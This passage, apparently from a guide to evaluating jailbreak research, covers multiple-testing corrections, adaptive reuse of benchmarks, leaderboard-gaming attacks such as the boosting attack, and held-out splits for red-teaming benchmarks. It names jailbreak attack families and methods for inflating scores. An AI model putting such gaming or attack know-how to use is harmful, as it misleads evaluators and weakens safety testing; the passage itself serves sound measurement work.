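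*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), a study of model behavior, reports 18 tests at the 0.05 level and argues that correcting them mechanically would not make the paper more honest, because each result already comes with an effect size, a standard error and, where relevant, a statement of what would make it confirmatory. It also discloses that two tests were repeated on more data after the first p-values, 0.061 and 0.122, seemed inconclusive. This disclosure lets readers make their own corrections, which is more useful than a corrected table that hides how many tests came before it. But 18 tests of true null hypotheses would yield 0.9 false positives on average, and many readers will look only at the individual p-values. Reporting both corrected and uncorrected p-values would take almost no extra work.

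*ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 16 models notice needs that a user has implied but not stated. It calculated the correlation between every pair of measures among its own three scores and six standard benchmarks, 36 pairs in total. Without correction, 33 correlations were significant. All 33 remained significant after Benjamini–Hochberg correction, and 26 did after Holm correction.

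Benjamini–Hochberg removed none of the significant correlations because so many of them were strong. At rank 33 of 36, its threshold is 0.046, close to the uncorrected 0.05. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* found a similar pattern in sets of 63 related tests on math problems. In each set, 84% to 91% of the tests were significant both before correction and after Benjamini–Hochberg, compared with 65% to 84% after Holm.

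Three of Recovery's six correlations with the standard benchmarks were significant under Benjamini–Hochberg and none under Holm. Harfi and colleagues present this as support for their view that Recovery measures something different, but a stricter correction also makes a real correlation easier to miss. With only 16 models, a correlation had to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the step where Holm stopped, so a moderate correlation would usually fail. Their better evidence is a direct comparison. Recovery's average correlation with the standard benchmarks was 0.51, compared with 0.83 among the standard benchmarks themselves, and the 95% interval for the gap ran from 0.08 to 0.57.

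### What a correction cannot repair

A correction covers only the tests that the researcher includes. Suppose someone tries 100 attacks and reports the best 10, the strongest with a p-value of 0.004. That result passes the Bonferroni threshold for 10 tests (0.005) but not the one for 100 (0.0005). Readers can't detect that the correction left out 90 tests unless they know how many attacks the researcher tried.

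Choosing the family of tests after seeing the results can make a correction meaningless. If a researcher applies Benjamini–Hochberg at the 0.05 level only to results already below 0.05, all of them will survive, because the largest p-value is compared with 0.05. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) ran this kind of check on 30 headline findings, 16 of them about attacks on models that make predictions from tables of data. All 30 survived, and the paper rightly calls the check "a weak sieve". The Holm corrections it had already applied across the eight attacks on each model are more informative.

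Corrections also leave effect sizes inflated, and a stricter threshold inflates the surviving estimates more. In the earlier example, two attacks have true success rates of 50% and 60%, and each is tested on its own 100 objectives. The true lead is 10 points, but when the better attack's lead is significant at the 0.05 level, it averages about 18. If this is one of 45 pairs and the researcher uses Bonferroni, the lead will survive only about 3% of the time, and it will then average about 26 points. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026), an experiment on how language models turn written theories into programs, reports that one of its 20 preregistered tests passed the Bonferroni threshold and warns that this is not a statement about the size of the effect.

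Losing significance after correction isn't evidence that two methods perform equally well, either. In the Vicuna example, the advantage of in-context examples was no longer significant after correction, but they still succeeded on ten more objectives than the baseline. The data are compatible with both no advantage and a large one.

A correction can't fix a biased judge. When Wan and colleagues compared Llama 2 and Llama 3, two judges found differences that the human labels did not support. The HarmBench classifier's difference had a p-value of 0.03 before correction and was no longer significant after Holm correction. OpenAI Moderation's difference remained significant because that judge flagged more of Llama 3's responses than Llama 2's.

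## What happens when the same test set is used again and again

Corrections for multiple testing work only if the p-values are valid, and the way researchers develop attacks often makes them invalid. A researcher runs an attack on a benchmark, sees where it fails, rewrites it, and runs the new version on the same objectives. Choosing the next method based on earlier scores on the same test set is called adaptive reuse.

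For methods fixed in advance, a large number of tests does little harm. If someone fixes $k$ methods and then scores them all on $n$ independent items, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$P(\text{some score is off by more than } \varepsilon) \le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

With 1,000 methods and 1,000 items, there is at least a 95% chance that every score is within 7.3 percentage points of its true value. With a million methods, the margin is only 9.4 points.

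The proof does not hold when the test set is reused adaptively. If the first score influences the design of the second method, that method depends on the test items, because the score depends on them. The new method may then be fitted to chance variation in the earlier scores. Keeping the items secret doesn't prevent this, since the scores contain information about them.

### Climbing a leaderboard by guessing

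Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a "boosting attack" that shows how large the error can get. It applies to a contest with hidden yes-or-no answers, in which participants submit lists of answers and see their scores:

1. Submit many lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the kept lists gave.

Zheng's *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) simulated a version that also uses the low-scoring lists, by reversing all their answers. On 1,000 questions, the score rose from 50% to about 80% within 1,000 submissions. The participant would still get only about half of any other questions right.

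The arithmetic is simple. A random list of 1,000 answers scores 1.3 points above or below 50% on average, so after the reversals a typical list is right on 51.3% of the questions. A majority vote adds up these small advantages. After $k$ lists on $n$ questions, the expected score is about

$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi n}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. This gives 60% after 100 lists and 79% after 1,000. Simply picking the best of 1,000 random lists would give only about 55%.

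The 79% score would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 1,001 submissions, because it is 18 standard errors above 50%. The correction accounts for the number of submissions, but not for the fact that the last one was built from the scores of the others.

Blum and Hardt prove that the attack can produce an error of order $\sqrt{k/n}$, whereas methods fixed in advance have an error of order $\sqrt{\log k/n}$. They also ran the attack on 12,000 simulated labels, of which 4,000 counted toward the public score. The final submission did much better than chance on those 4,000 but no better than chance on the other 8,000. The attack works whenever scores are accurate to within about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 labels. Kaggle, a company that hosts prediction contests, rounded its scores to five decimal places, far too fine to stop the attack.

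Zheng shows that someone with two accounts can reach a perfect score even on a leaderboard that hides scores and displays only exact ranks. They do this by changing one answer at a time and watching which account is ahead.

Even an honest researcher who keeps every change that raised a benchmark score and drops every change that lowered it will keep some changes that helped only by luck. This is similar to submitting random answers and keeping the ones that score well.

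### Releasing less information

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a reusable holdout. Researchers explore a training set freely, but can consult the holdout set only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. Each time they want to check a result, the algorithm does the following:

1. It compares the result on the training set with the result on the holdout set.
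2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, it returns the training result. Researchers learn only that the holdout roughly agrees.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout result with random noise added, and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The algorithm also adds noise to the threshold, a technique from differential privacy that limits how much any single data point can affect what the algorithm releases. Researchers then learn too little about individual holdout items to fit a method to them.

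Dwork and colleagues tested this on artificial data, with 10,000 examples in each of the training and holdout sets and 10,000 variables, none related to the labels. A simulated analyst kept variables that correlated with the labels in both sets, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. On an ordinary holdout set, the classifier's measured accuracy was over 63%, although its true accuracy was 50%. With Thresholdout and a threshold of 4 points, the estimate was within about 4 points of the true accuracy. When 20 of the variables carried some information, the analyst using Thresholdout still found a good classifier.

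The guarantee allows the number of checks to grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number that reveal overfitting grows more slowly than the square of that size. But the constants are very large, and the main theorem requires about 17 million holdout items to guarantee 1,000 answers to within 10 points with a budget of 10. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their experiments and say that the theoretical ones are not for direct use.

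Even the looser settings would not suit a typical jailbreak benchmark. With 100 objectives in each set and an ASR near 50%, the two results would differ by more than 4 percentage points about half the time by chance alone, so the budget would soon run out.

#### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's solution is simpler because it has a narrower aim. A leaderboard doesn't need an accurate score for every submission, only for the best one so far. Let $s_t$ be the score of submission $t$, $R_{t-1}$ the score on display and $\eta$ a chosen margin. The Ladder then displays

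$$R_t = \begin{cases} s_t \text{ rounded to a multiple of } \eta & \text{if } s_t > R_{t-1} + \eta,\\ R_{t-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A participant who fails to beat the previous best by the margin learns nothing else about the new submission.

With a margin of 10 points, the displayed score can rise only about ten times, however many submissions there are. By Blum and Hardt's counting argument, about 180 bits are then enough to record all the feedback from 1,000 submissions, compared with about 10,000 bits for exact scores on 1,000 items. A participant who follows a fixed strategy chooses each submission based on the feedback so far, so limiting the possible feedback also limits the possible submissions. The ordinary error bound can then cover all of them at once. The error is of order $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, which barely grows with the number of submissions, $k$.

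The margin is hard to choose in advance in practice, so Blum and Hardt also offer a version that requires an improvement of about one standard error. Under the boosting attack, this version's error was no larger than one would expect from picking the best of many random submissions. The attack fails because records become rare, which leaves few lists to combine. Even with no margin, 1,000 random submissions would set only seven or eight records on average.

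They also applied this version to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality. The rankings hardly changed, with only a few swaps in the top ten. This suggests that the Ladder does little harm to honest participants, but it is weaker evidence that the Ladder protects against overfitting, because the contest had little overfitting to begin with.

The Ladder needs a lot of data. Zheng's rule of thumb is 1,000 items for a precision of 10 points and a million for a precision of 1 point, but this leaves out constants and logarithms. For 1,000 submissions and 95% confidence, Zheng's theorem requires about 25,000 items to guarantee a precision of 10 points.

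The Ladder also has known weaknesses. Participants can get around it by opening many accounts, and Zheng found an attack on the version without a fixed margin. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports another weakness that causes severe overfitting when the test set is small. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, describes a further attack and a randomized Ladder that resists it. The randomized version has an error of order $n^{-0.4}$ instead of $n^{-1/3}$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

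Blum and Hardt suggest that many researchers already behave as if they were using the Ladder mechanism. If they look at a test score only to see whether a new method clearly beats the previous best, they learn little about the test set. That could explain why heavily used test sets often stay more reliable than the worst-case theory implies.

### New test sets for old image benchmarks

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested whether years of reuse had inflated scores on two image-recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could to build new test sets, with 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, and then used them to test models from about a decade of research.

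Every model did worse on the new images, with accuracy falling by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. With 10,000 images, sampling error is at most about one point, so either the models had adapted to the old images or the new images were harder. Comparing many models can separate these explanations. If adaptation were the main cause, newer models should have lost more, because their developers could learn from more past scores.

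Recht and colleagues found the opposite. The best straight-line fits were

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.69 \times \text{old accuracy} - 72.7 \quad \text{(CIFAR-10)},$$

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2 \quad \text{(ImageNet)},$$

with accuracies in percent. Each point gained on the old images was worth more than a point on the new ones. The order of the models barely changed. On ImageNet, the top model fell to third and the fourth rose to first, but both scored 72.2%.

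The steep slope for CIFAR-10 is consistent with a test that was harder for every model by the same amount, so it doesn't mean that newer models were less affected. Scores near 100% have little room to differ, and a harder test spreads them out. To correct for this, Recht and colleagues also used the probit scale, which converts each accuracy to a position on the normal curve. On that scale, a model that fell from 98.4% to 95.5% and a much older one that fell from 85.6% to 73.1% both lost about 0.45 units.

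A further experiment supports the explanation that the new images were harder. Recht and colleagues built three versions of the new ImageNet test set, all correctly labeled, which differed in how many crowd workers had to agree that an image showed the right object. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the version whose agreement rates were closest to ImageNet's, 3.2 points lower on a stricter version, and 2.1 points higher on the strictest. A small change in how people pick test items can change scores more than years of reuse apparently did.

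Recht and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot show whether reuse raised every model's score by the same amount, because the order and the slope would look the same either way. The study is therefore good evidence that the rankings were sound, but weaker evidence about the scores themselves.

### Kaggle contests

Kaggle competitions don't need a newly built matching test set, because the organizers split one dataset into a public part, which participants can score against repeatedly, and a private part, which decides the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) compared the public and private results of 112 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. These competitions covered many more kinds of data than the image study and included many more participants with a reason to climb the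 public ranking.

There are exceptions. In a contest on detecting the Higgs boson, with close to 2,000 participants, the team that led the public leaderboard finished eighth. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team said it had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also identifies contests with large average gaps between public and private scores.

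A system can fall in rank by chance, without overfitting. In *MS MARCO* (2021), an analysis of a search engine benchmark, the system ranked first on public queries had an expected rank of third or fourth on private queries with the same type of labels. There were only 45 private queries, against 5,793 public ones, so chance could easily account for a drop that small.

### Why similar models do less damage

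Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, offer another reason why heavy reuse did so little harm. When models get the same images right and wrong, chance raises or lowers their scores together, as it does for similar variants of an attack. Across 66 ImageNet models, an average pair were both right or both wrong on 85% of images. Models with the same accuracies but unrelated errors would have agreed on 62%.

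They then calculated how many models researchers could test on ImageNet's 50,000 images and still have a 95% chance that every score is within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. The standard calculation gives 257,397 models, and accounting for the similarity between models gives about four times as many. This is a small improvement because the error grows slowly with the number of models. Even without accounting for similarity, testing four times as many models would only widen the margin from 1 point to about 1.05.

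Under the stronger assumption that some images are easy for every model and errors on the rest are independent, the number rises to about 100 million. These figures are for models chosen in advance. Mania and colleagues prove that similarity can also help when the test set is reused adaptively. In an automated search for CIFAR-10 models, they found that the candidates agreed on about 97.5% of images. Similarity and Ladder-like behavior are probably both part of the explanation, but neither study shows how much each contributes.

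### Language models and leaked questions

The best-known replication for language models is GSM1k, which researchers at Scale AI published in 2024. They commissioned about 1,000 new school arithmetic problems to match those in GSM8k, a popular public benchmark. Some model families scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while many of the strongest models showed little sign of overfitting. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8k problems tended to have larger drops in score.

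That pattern suggests some models had memorized benchmark problems during training. Such contamination differs from adaptive reuse because it can inflate a score even if no developer ever looked at earlier scores. Keeping the questions private prevents contamination but not adaptive reuse, as the boosting attack shows.

### When a leaderboard has many scores

Most of this reassuring evidence comes from benchmarks with one main score. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies leaderboards that score each model on several criteria and let users choose how to weight those criteria.

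Suppose three models have these error rates on two tasks.

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| B | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| C | 90% | 10% | 50% |

If developers submit the models in this order to a Ladder that uses equal weights, C sets no record and its developer learns almost nothing. But C beats the previous best on task 2 by 30 points, so a leaderboard that serves users who care only about that task has to reveal C's score. With more criteria, many more submissions can be the best under some weighting, and each score revealed gives developers more information about the test items.

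Allouah and Duchi calculated how large a test set must be to keep the best-so-far scores accurate over $k$ adaptive submissions. For any fixed number of criteria, the required size grows in proportion to $\log k$. Once the number of criteria is at least a constant multiple of $\log k$, the required size grows in proportion to $\sqrt{k}$. Going from 1,000 submissions to a million then requires a test set about 32 times as large, instead of twice as large. A leaderboard that shows only the approximate winner, without scores, still needs a test set that grows like $\sqrt{k}$.

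The result requires that users can combine criteria freely. If each comparison uses a single criterion, growth like $\sqrt{k}$ begins only when there are about as many criteria as submissions. Separate columns are therefore much safer than adjustable weights, at least when the leaderboard reveals only the best score in each column.

#### Attacks on four real benchmarks

They also attacked saved results from four language-model benchmarks. Each submission was a router, a rule that sends each question to one of two existing models. The attacker submitted thousands of routers that chose between the models at random, then built a final router by majority vote among those the feedback had favored, much as in the boosting attack. The final router was a "false winner" if it ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones.

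Under single-score feedback, the attacker saw a score only when a router set a new overall record. Under richer feedback, the attacker saw a router's score on each task, unless an earlier submission had scored at least as well on every task and better on at least one.

| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused questions | False winners, richer feedback | False winners, single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 93.2% | 56.0% |
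| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | | | 95.2% | 48.5% |

The final router never ranked first on the held-out questions in 250 trials per benchmark. HELM Lite is the clearest example of why the type of feedback matters, because the attacker saw the scores of almost 13,000 random routers under richer feedback and almost none under single-score feedback.

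Even single-score feedback produced false winners in about half of the trials. The rate was highest on LiveBench, which had by far the fewest questions, even though the attacker made only 2,048 submissions there, compared with 32,768 on the others. The four benchmarks differ in many ways, so these results can't prove that size was the reason, but in theory smaller test sets should produce more false winners. Requiring each improvement to exceed half a point cut the rate of false winners on HELM Capabilities to 66.8% with richer feedback and 8.4% with a single score.

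These were deliberate attacks, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the same problem. But their results weaken one argument for trusting reused benchmarks, because responding only to clear improvements over the previous best offers much less protection when there are many ways to be best.

### Does the reassurance carry over to red teaming?

None of these studies tested jailbreak benchmarks, so applying their findings to red teaming is an inference. Most of the differences between the two settings suggest that overfitting would be worse in red teaming.

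The best-known jailbreak benchmarks differ from ImageNet most clearly in size. They have between 100 and 520 objectives, while ImageNet has 50,000 test images. The error from the boosting attack depends on the ratio of submissions to items, so 100 submissions on 100 items could cause as much error as 1,000 submissions on 1,000 items. The Ladder would not be practical at this size because, by Zheng's rule of thumb, 100 objectives allow a precision of about 22 points, which is too coarse to separate most attacks.

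The objectives in these benchmarks are also public, whereas Thresholdout and the Ladder both require an organizer to control access to the test set. Anyone can download one of these benchmarks, run it privately as often as they like, and see the verdict on every objective, which is much more information than Allouah and Duchi's attacker had. Developers can also train their models to refuse the listed requests, which would make the models look safer than they are on other requests.

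Leaderboards also split their results by type of harm and by target, and researchers can use these breakdowns to inflate a score further. In the earlier example, the best of 20 equally good variants scored about 59% on 100 objectives, although its true ASR was 50%. Suppose those objectives fall into ten categories of ten, and the researcher builds a combined attack that uses, in each category, the variant that did best there. The researcher could not build this attack from overall scores alone. If the variants' successes are independent and would be the same on a rerun, the combined attack will score about 79% on average, but it would still succeed only 50% of the time on new objectives. Because it makes one attempt per objective, its stated budget would not include the 20 runs used to build it.

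The results of real variants are partly correlated, which would reduce the inflation, but possibly by less than for image models. In the experiment by Maple and colleagues described earlier, three PAIR templates together broke 88% of requests to Mistral 7B. If their successes were unrelated, that figure would be about 93%. If the best template broke every request that the others did, it would be 69%. The actual figure is much closer to the one for unrelated successes, though this is one attack on one model, and some of the variation came from random sampling.

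There are also reasons to expect less overfitting. In a contest with hidden labels, a lucky guess earns a point, whereas an attack earns one only if the target produces a harmful response or the judge makes a mistake. Apart from judge errors, the combined attack did break 79 of the 100 objectives, but that rate would not hold for new ones. Some published attacks beat older ones by margins too large for this kind of luck to explain. Developers also replace their models often, and testing on a new model removes the luck specific to the old one, though not the luck in the choice of objectives.

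Researchers reuse judges as well as objectives. Testing an attack on new objectives would not reveal that it exploits a judge's errors if the same judge scored the results.

Researchers could measure adaptation to a benchmark directly by repeating Recht and colleagues' design. They would write new objectives using an existing benchmark's procedure, then run attacks published before and after the benchmark's release on both the old and new objectives. The older attacks can't have adapted to the benchmark, so any change in their scores would show how much the difficulty had changed. A larger drop for the newer attacks would be evidence of adaptation. The study would need many attacks or many new objectives, because 100 objectives in each set would usually be too few to detect a real 10-point drop for a single attack.

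## Held-out objectives and held-out models

Testing a finished attack on held-out objectives, which played no part in its development, removes the effect of tuning to the old objectives. But if the target and the judge stay the same, the attack may still be exploiting a weakness specific to either.

In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write attacks for a list of harmful goals. On new prompts for the same goals, training raised its attack success rate (ASR) from 34% to 85%. On goals left out of training, ASR rose from 21% to 29%, a gain of about 8 points instead of 51. The new goals may not explain the whole difference, because the judge changed too. A language model with written criteria scored the familiar goals, much as in training, while separate detection programs scored the new ones.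 Scoring both sets of goals with both kinds of judge would have separated the two effects.

### What each claim requires

| Claim about an attack | What must be new in the final test |
|---|---|
| It works on other requests of the same kind | Objectives |
| It works on other models | Targets, preferably from other model families |
| Its success doesn't come from one judge's mistakes | Judge |
| It works on other kinds of harm | Whole categories of objectives |

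A researcher who wants to claim that an attack works on new requests and new models at once needs to test it on request-model pairs in which both are new. Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina (2025), in *Data splitting to avoid information leakage with DataSAIL*, describe the same problem for drugs and the proteins they act on. Their software discards any pair that joins a training drug to a test protein or a test drug to a training protein.

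In red teaming, such mixed pairs are still useful. Suppose a researcher develops an attack on 100 of 400 objectives and 5 of 10 targets. Of the 4,000 possible pairs, 500 belong to development and 1,500 combine new objectives with new targets. Another 1,500 combine new objectives with old targets, and 500 combine old objectives with new targets. If the attack fails on the fully new pairs, the mixed pairs can show whether the objectives or the targets are responsible.

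*HarmBench* (2024) holds out both objectives and a judge. It has 100 objectives for development and 410 for testing, and it provides a separate development judge for attacks that need feedback during their search. Its rules forbid optimizing an attack against the test judge. The paper argues that the two judges are distinct enough because the development judge made 51 errors and the test judge made 41, but only 26 of these overlap. However, on roughly 600 labeled responses, only about four errors would have overlapped if the judges' errors were unrelated. The development judge shares most of the test judge's errors, so an attack optimized to fool one will often fool the other. They probably share these errors because the developers trained the development judge on half of the test judge's training data.

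A new judge is usually the easiest thing to add, because it can score saved responses without any new attack runs. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of defenses, rescored the responses behind its main comparisons with three more judges from three providers. The direction of every comparison was the same under all four judges, but the success rates differed.

### Why a random split can fail

If a benchmark contains near-duplicates, a random split puts copies of the same request on both sides of the split. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found that, at a similarity threshold of 0.95, over 45% of AdvBench's 520 objectives were nearly identical to at least one other. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of a sample of the same size from the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K.

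Suppose a random split sends a share $f$ of objectives to development. For a test objective from a group of $m$ near-duplicates, the probability that development includes at least one of the others is

$$1-(1-f)^{m-1}.$$

When objectives are split evenly at random, the chance that a group of near-duplicates ends up on both sides is 50% for a pair and 94% for a group of five. AdvBench's 24 requests for bomb-making instructions would almost certainly end up on both sides, so an attack tuned on a dozen of them would be tested on very similar requests.

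*E-Waste-Bench* (2026), an image benchmark, measures this problem as the share of test items with a near-duplicate in the training set. The share was 75% for a random split and zero when each group of near-duplicates was kept on the same side of the split. Established benchmarks can have the problem for years. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) examined 128 datasets in a standard time-series archive and found that 41 had test sets that weren't independent of their training sets.

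Near-duplicate objectives are less of a problem for held-out testing in HarmBench than in AdvBench. Golchin and Wetter classed 16% of HarmBench's objectives as duplicates at the 0.85 threshold. A fifth of its text objectives are set aside for development. If the duplicates came in pairs and the split were random, only about 3% of test objectives would have a near-copy in the development set.

### Splitting by cluster

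The remedy is to keep similar objectives together. Lavertu, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *Refnd*, describe a method for biological data that also suits a list of harmful requests:

1. Measure how similar each pair of objectives is.
2. Link every pair whose similarity is above a chosen threshold.
3. Treat all objectives connected by links, directly or through others, as one cluster.
4. Assign each cluster entirely to development or entirely to the test.

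Joeres and colleagues add a condition to the last step, which is to keep the mix of categories similar on both sides.

If A resembles B and B resembles C, all three join one cluster, and a long chain of such links may pull most of the benchmark into a single cluster. With AdvBench this could easily happen at the 0.85 threshold. Lavertu and colleagues then divide large clusters into denser groups, assign those groups to the two sides, and delete any development item still linked to a test item. The deletions shrink only the development set.

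The threshold is another researcher degree of freedom, so researchers should fix it before seeing any scores. Software that compares wording can also fail to match differently worded requests for the same thing, so someone should read through the clusters.

Lavertu and colleagues tested their splitting method on 11,059 peptides (short chains of amino acids). Models that predict how well a peptide stops bacteria scored lower with this split than with a random one. The researchers call the lower scores more realistic, which is plausible, but a harder test isn't necessarily more accurate. Joeres and colleagues define leakage relative to the intended use, so test items are too similar to the training data if they resemble it more than future cases will. If the claim is about new requests, test objectives that nearly copy the development objectives are clearly too similar.

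### A design with 400 objectives

Suppose a researcher has 400 independent objectives and wants to choose between two variants of an attack, then compare the winner with a rival. Using more objectives for development makes the choice of variant more reliable but leaves fewer for testing, which makes the final comparison less precise. The table assumes success rates near 50%, two variants whose true rates differ by 5 percentage points, and attacks that get the same verdict on 80% of objectives. The last two columns give the power of a paired test at the 0.05 level.

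| Development | Test | Chance of choosing the better variant | 95% margin of error for one ASR | Power if the true lead over the rival is 10 points | Power if it is 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 350 | 79% | ±5.2 points | 99% | 55% |
| 100 | 300 | 87% | ±5.7 points | 98% | 49% |
| 200 | 200 | 94% | ±6.9 points | 89% | 35% |
| 300 | 100 | 97% | ±9.8 points | 61% | 20% |

Using all 400 objectives for both purposes would give a margin of ±4.9 points and a nominal power of 61% for a 5-point lead. Holding out 300 therefore reduces power by 12 points when the lead is small and by almost nothing when it is large, but it removes the winner's curse. If the researcher had tried 20 equally good variants on all 400, the top scorer's result would be about 3 points too high on average, more than half of a 5-point lead.

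A split of 100 and 300 is a reasonable default here. An even split improves the choice of variant by 7 percentage points but cuts the power to detect a 5-point lead from 49% to 35%.

Splitting by cluster stops leakage between the two sides, but the test set still contains similar objectives. If the 300 test objectives come in clusters of four with a correlation of 0.2 within each cluster, they give about as much information as 188 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from ±5.7 points to ±7.2.

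#### Claims about new models and new categories

For claims that extend beyond the tested models or categories, the number of held-out models or categories matters more than the number of objectives. Suppose an attack's true ASR varies between models with a standard deviation of 20 points. The average over five held-out models then estimates the average for models in general with a standard error of about 9 points, even with unlimited objectives. Testing 20 models would halve that error.

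Categories are harder to add. If the 400 objectives fall into ten categories of 40, a researcher could reserve three categories to test the widest claim. With a standard deviation of 15 points between categories, the average over three would have a standard error of about 9 points, before counting sampling noise. Reserving those 120 objectives would also reduce the ordinary test set from 300 to 180 and the power to detect a 5-point lead from 49% to 32%. With 400 objectives, a test on new categories is precise enough to reveal a collapse like the one Padmakumar and colleagues found, but not to rank two entries with similar scores.

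### Building prompts on some models and scoring others

Automated attacks usually write different prompts for each target, so a difference between two models may partly reflect the prompts each one happened to face. Jailbreak Distillation, which Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Jailbreak Distillation*, gives every model the same prompts:

1. Run four existing attacks on four small development models, using 200 HarmBench objectives.
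2. Count how many of the development models each resulting prompt breaks.
3. Keep the 500 prompts with the highest counts and run them on other models.

On held-out models, these prompts succeeded 81.8% of the time on average, compared with 53.1% for a random 500 from the same pool and 18.4% for the original requests. The comparison with random prompts is the most informative because both sets came from the same attacks and were tested on the same models. It shows that success on the development models predicts success on other models.

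Zhang and colleagues also report that 10 of 13 held-out models had a higher ASR than the development models' average. This is weaker evidence because that average includes Llama 2 7B, an unusually cautious model. They write that every held-out model exceeded 60%, but another of their tables gives 7% for a version of Llama 3 8B trained to resist attacks.

Some held-out models were related to the development models, which could have made transfer look easier than it is. To check, the team rebuilt the benchmark without Llama models in development, and then without Gemma models. The ASRs of four related held-out models changed by at most 1.6 points.

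The prompts that break the most models are less useful for ranking models than random prompts. With the top 500, the 95% intervals were separate for 32 of 45 pairs of models, compared with 39 for random prompts. Scores bunch together near the top when nearly every prompt works on nearly every model. Choosing the best prompts for each objective in turn lowered the average attack success rate to 73.3% but separated 38 pairs. Rebuilding the benchmark with none of the original prompts reversed the order of four pairs, so the ranking is fairly stable.

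The method holds out models but not objectives, because it uses the same 200 requests for construction and scoring. Its results therefore support claims about other models but not about other requests.

Other recent work tests attacks beyond the setting that produced them. *GPT-Red* (2026), on OpenAI's automated red-teaming model, holds out entire scenarios and classes of attack, and replays attacks from training on versions of GPT that the red-teaming model did not train against. In *Claudini*, attack algorithms that AI agents had developed on other models reached an ASR of 100% on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist such attacks. The best earlier automated method reached 82%.

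### The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark

The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0, released in October 2026, compares each model with itself. Maple and colleagues sent 264 harmful prompts to eight open-weight models, first unmodified and then transformed by jailbreak attacks. The same judge scored both sets of responses. The benchmark's main measure, the Resilience Gap, is the increase in the share of unsafe responses:

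$$\text{Resilience Gap} = \text{unsafe share under attack} - \text{unsafe share at baseline}$$

A model that already answers harmful requests can have a small gap, so readers need the baseline as well.

Maple and colleagues tested each attack's settings on about 15 separate prompts and three models, and kept the settings with the highest ASRs. They meant to exclude from scoring any model used to build the attacks, but the eight they scored included Qwen 2.5 7B, which was used to help write one attack's prompts and was one of the three models used to choose settings. They disclose that Qwen's gap may be too high, and calculate that dropping the attack it was used to write would not change its grade. That calculation doesn't cover the settings of the other attacks, which they also chose partly for their success on Qwen.

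#### What is public

The 264 prompts come from a public set of about 12,000, so developers could have trained on them. MLCommons plans to use a private set in future versions. It withholds the transformed prompts, the identity and code of the attacks, and the judge's configuration. It publishes the broad types of attack, the scoring rules, the judge's error rates, each model's overall result, and the eight models' combined results for each type of harm.

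Maple and colleagues also withhold results for each model on each type of harm, because they decided that such sensitive figures should appear only with margins of error. They had 24 prompts per type of harm and a judge that returns only yes or no, so any margin would have covered sampling error but not the judge's mistakes. That is a good reason for caution, but they report the combined results by type of harm without margins too.

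#### What the results support

Readers can estimate some of the uncertainty from the number of baseline responses, which is 24 × 8 = 192 for each type of harm. For violent crimes, the unsafe share rose from 1.6%, or 3 responses, to 16.7% under attack, far more than chance would explain. For sexual content, it fell from 20.3% to 17.7%. The baseline figure alone has a standard error of about 3 points, so that fall could easily be due to chance.

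The average gap of 7.6 points describes few of the models well, because the three smaller models averaged about 21 points, which implies that the five larger ones averaged about zero. Role-play and template attacks produced the most unsafe responses, at 35.7%, while encoding tricks, direct commands to ignore the rules, and small changes to the text produced between 12% and 15%.

The judge's errors are a bigger problem. On the human-labeled responses, it missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. At those error rates, it would flag at least 37.9% of responses on average, however safe the model. But the benchmark's unsafe share was only 11.1% at baseline and 18.7% under attack, so the judge must have wrongly flagged a much smaller share of safe responses there, probably because the benchmark contained more plain refusals, which are easy to judge. The published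 error rates therefore can't be used to correct the scores. Maple and colleagues also note that responses to attacks are harder to judge than responses to plain requests, so part of the Resilience Gap may be judge error.

### Secrecy, aging and the cost of new objectives

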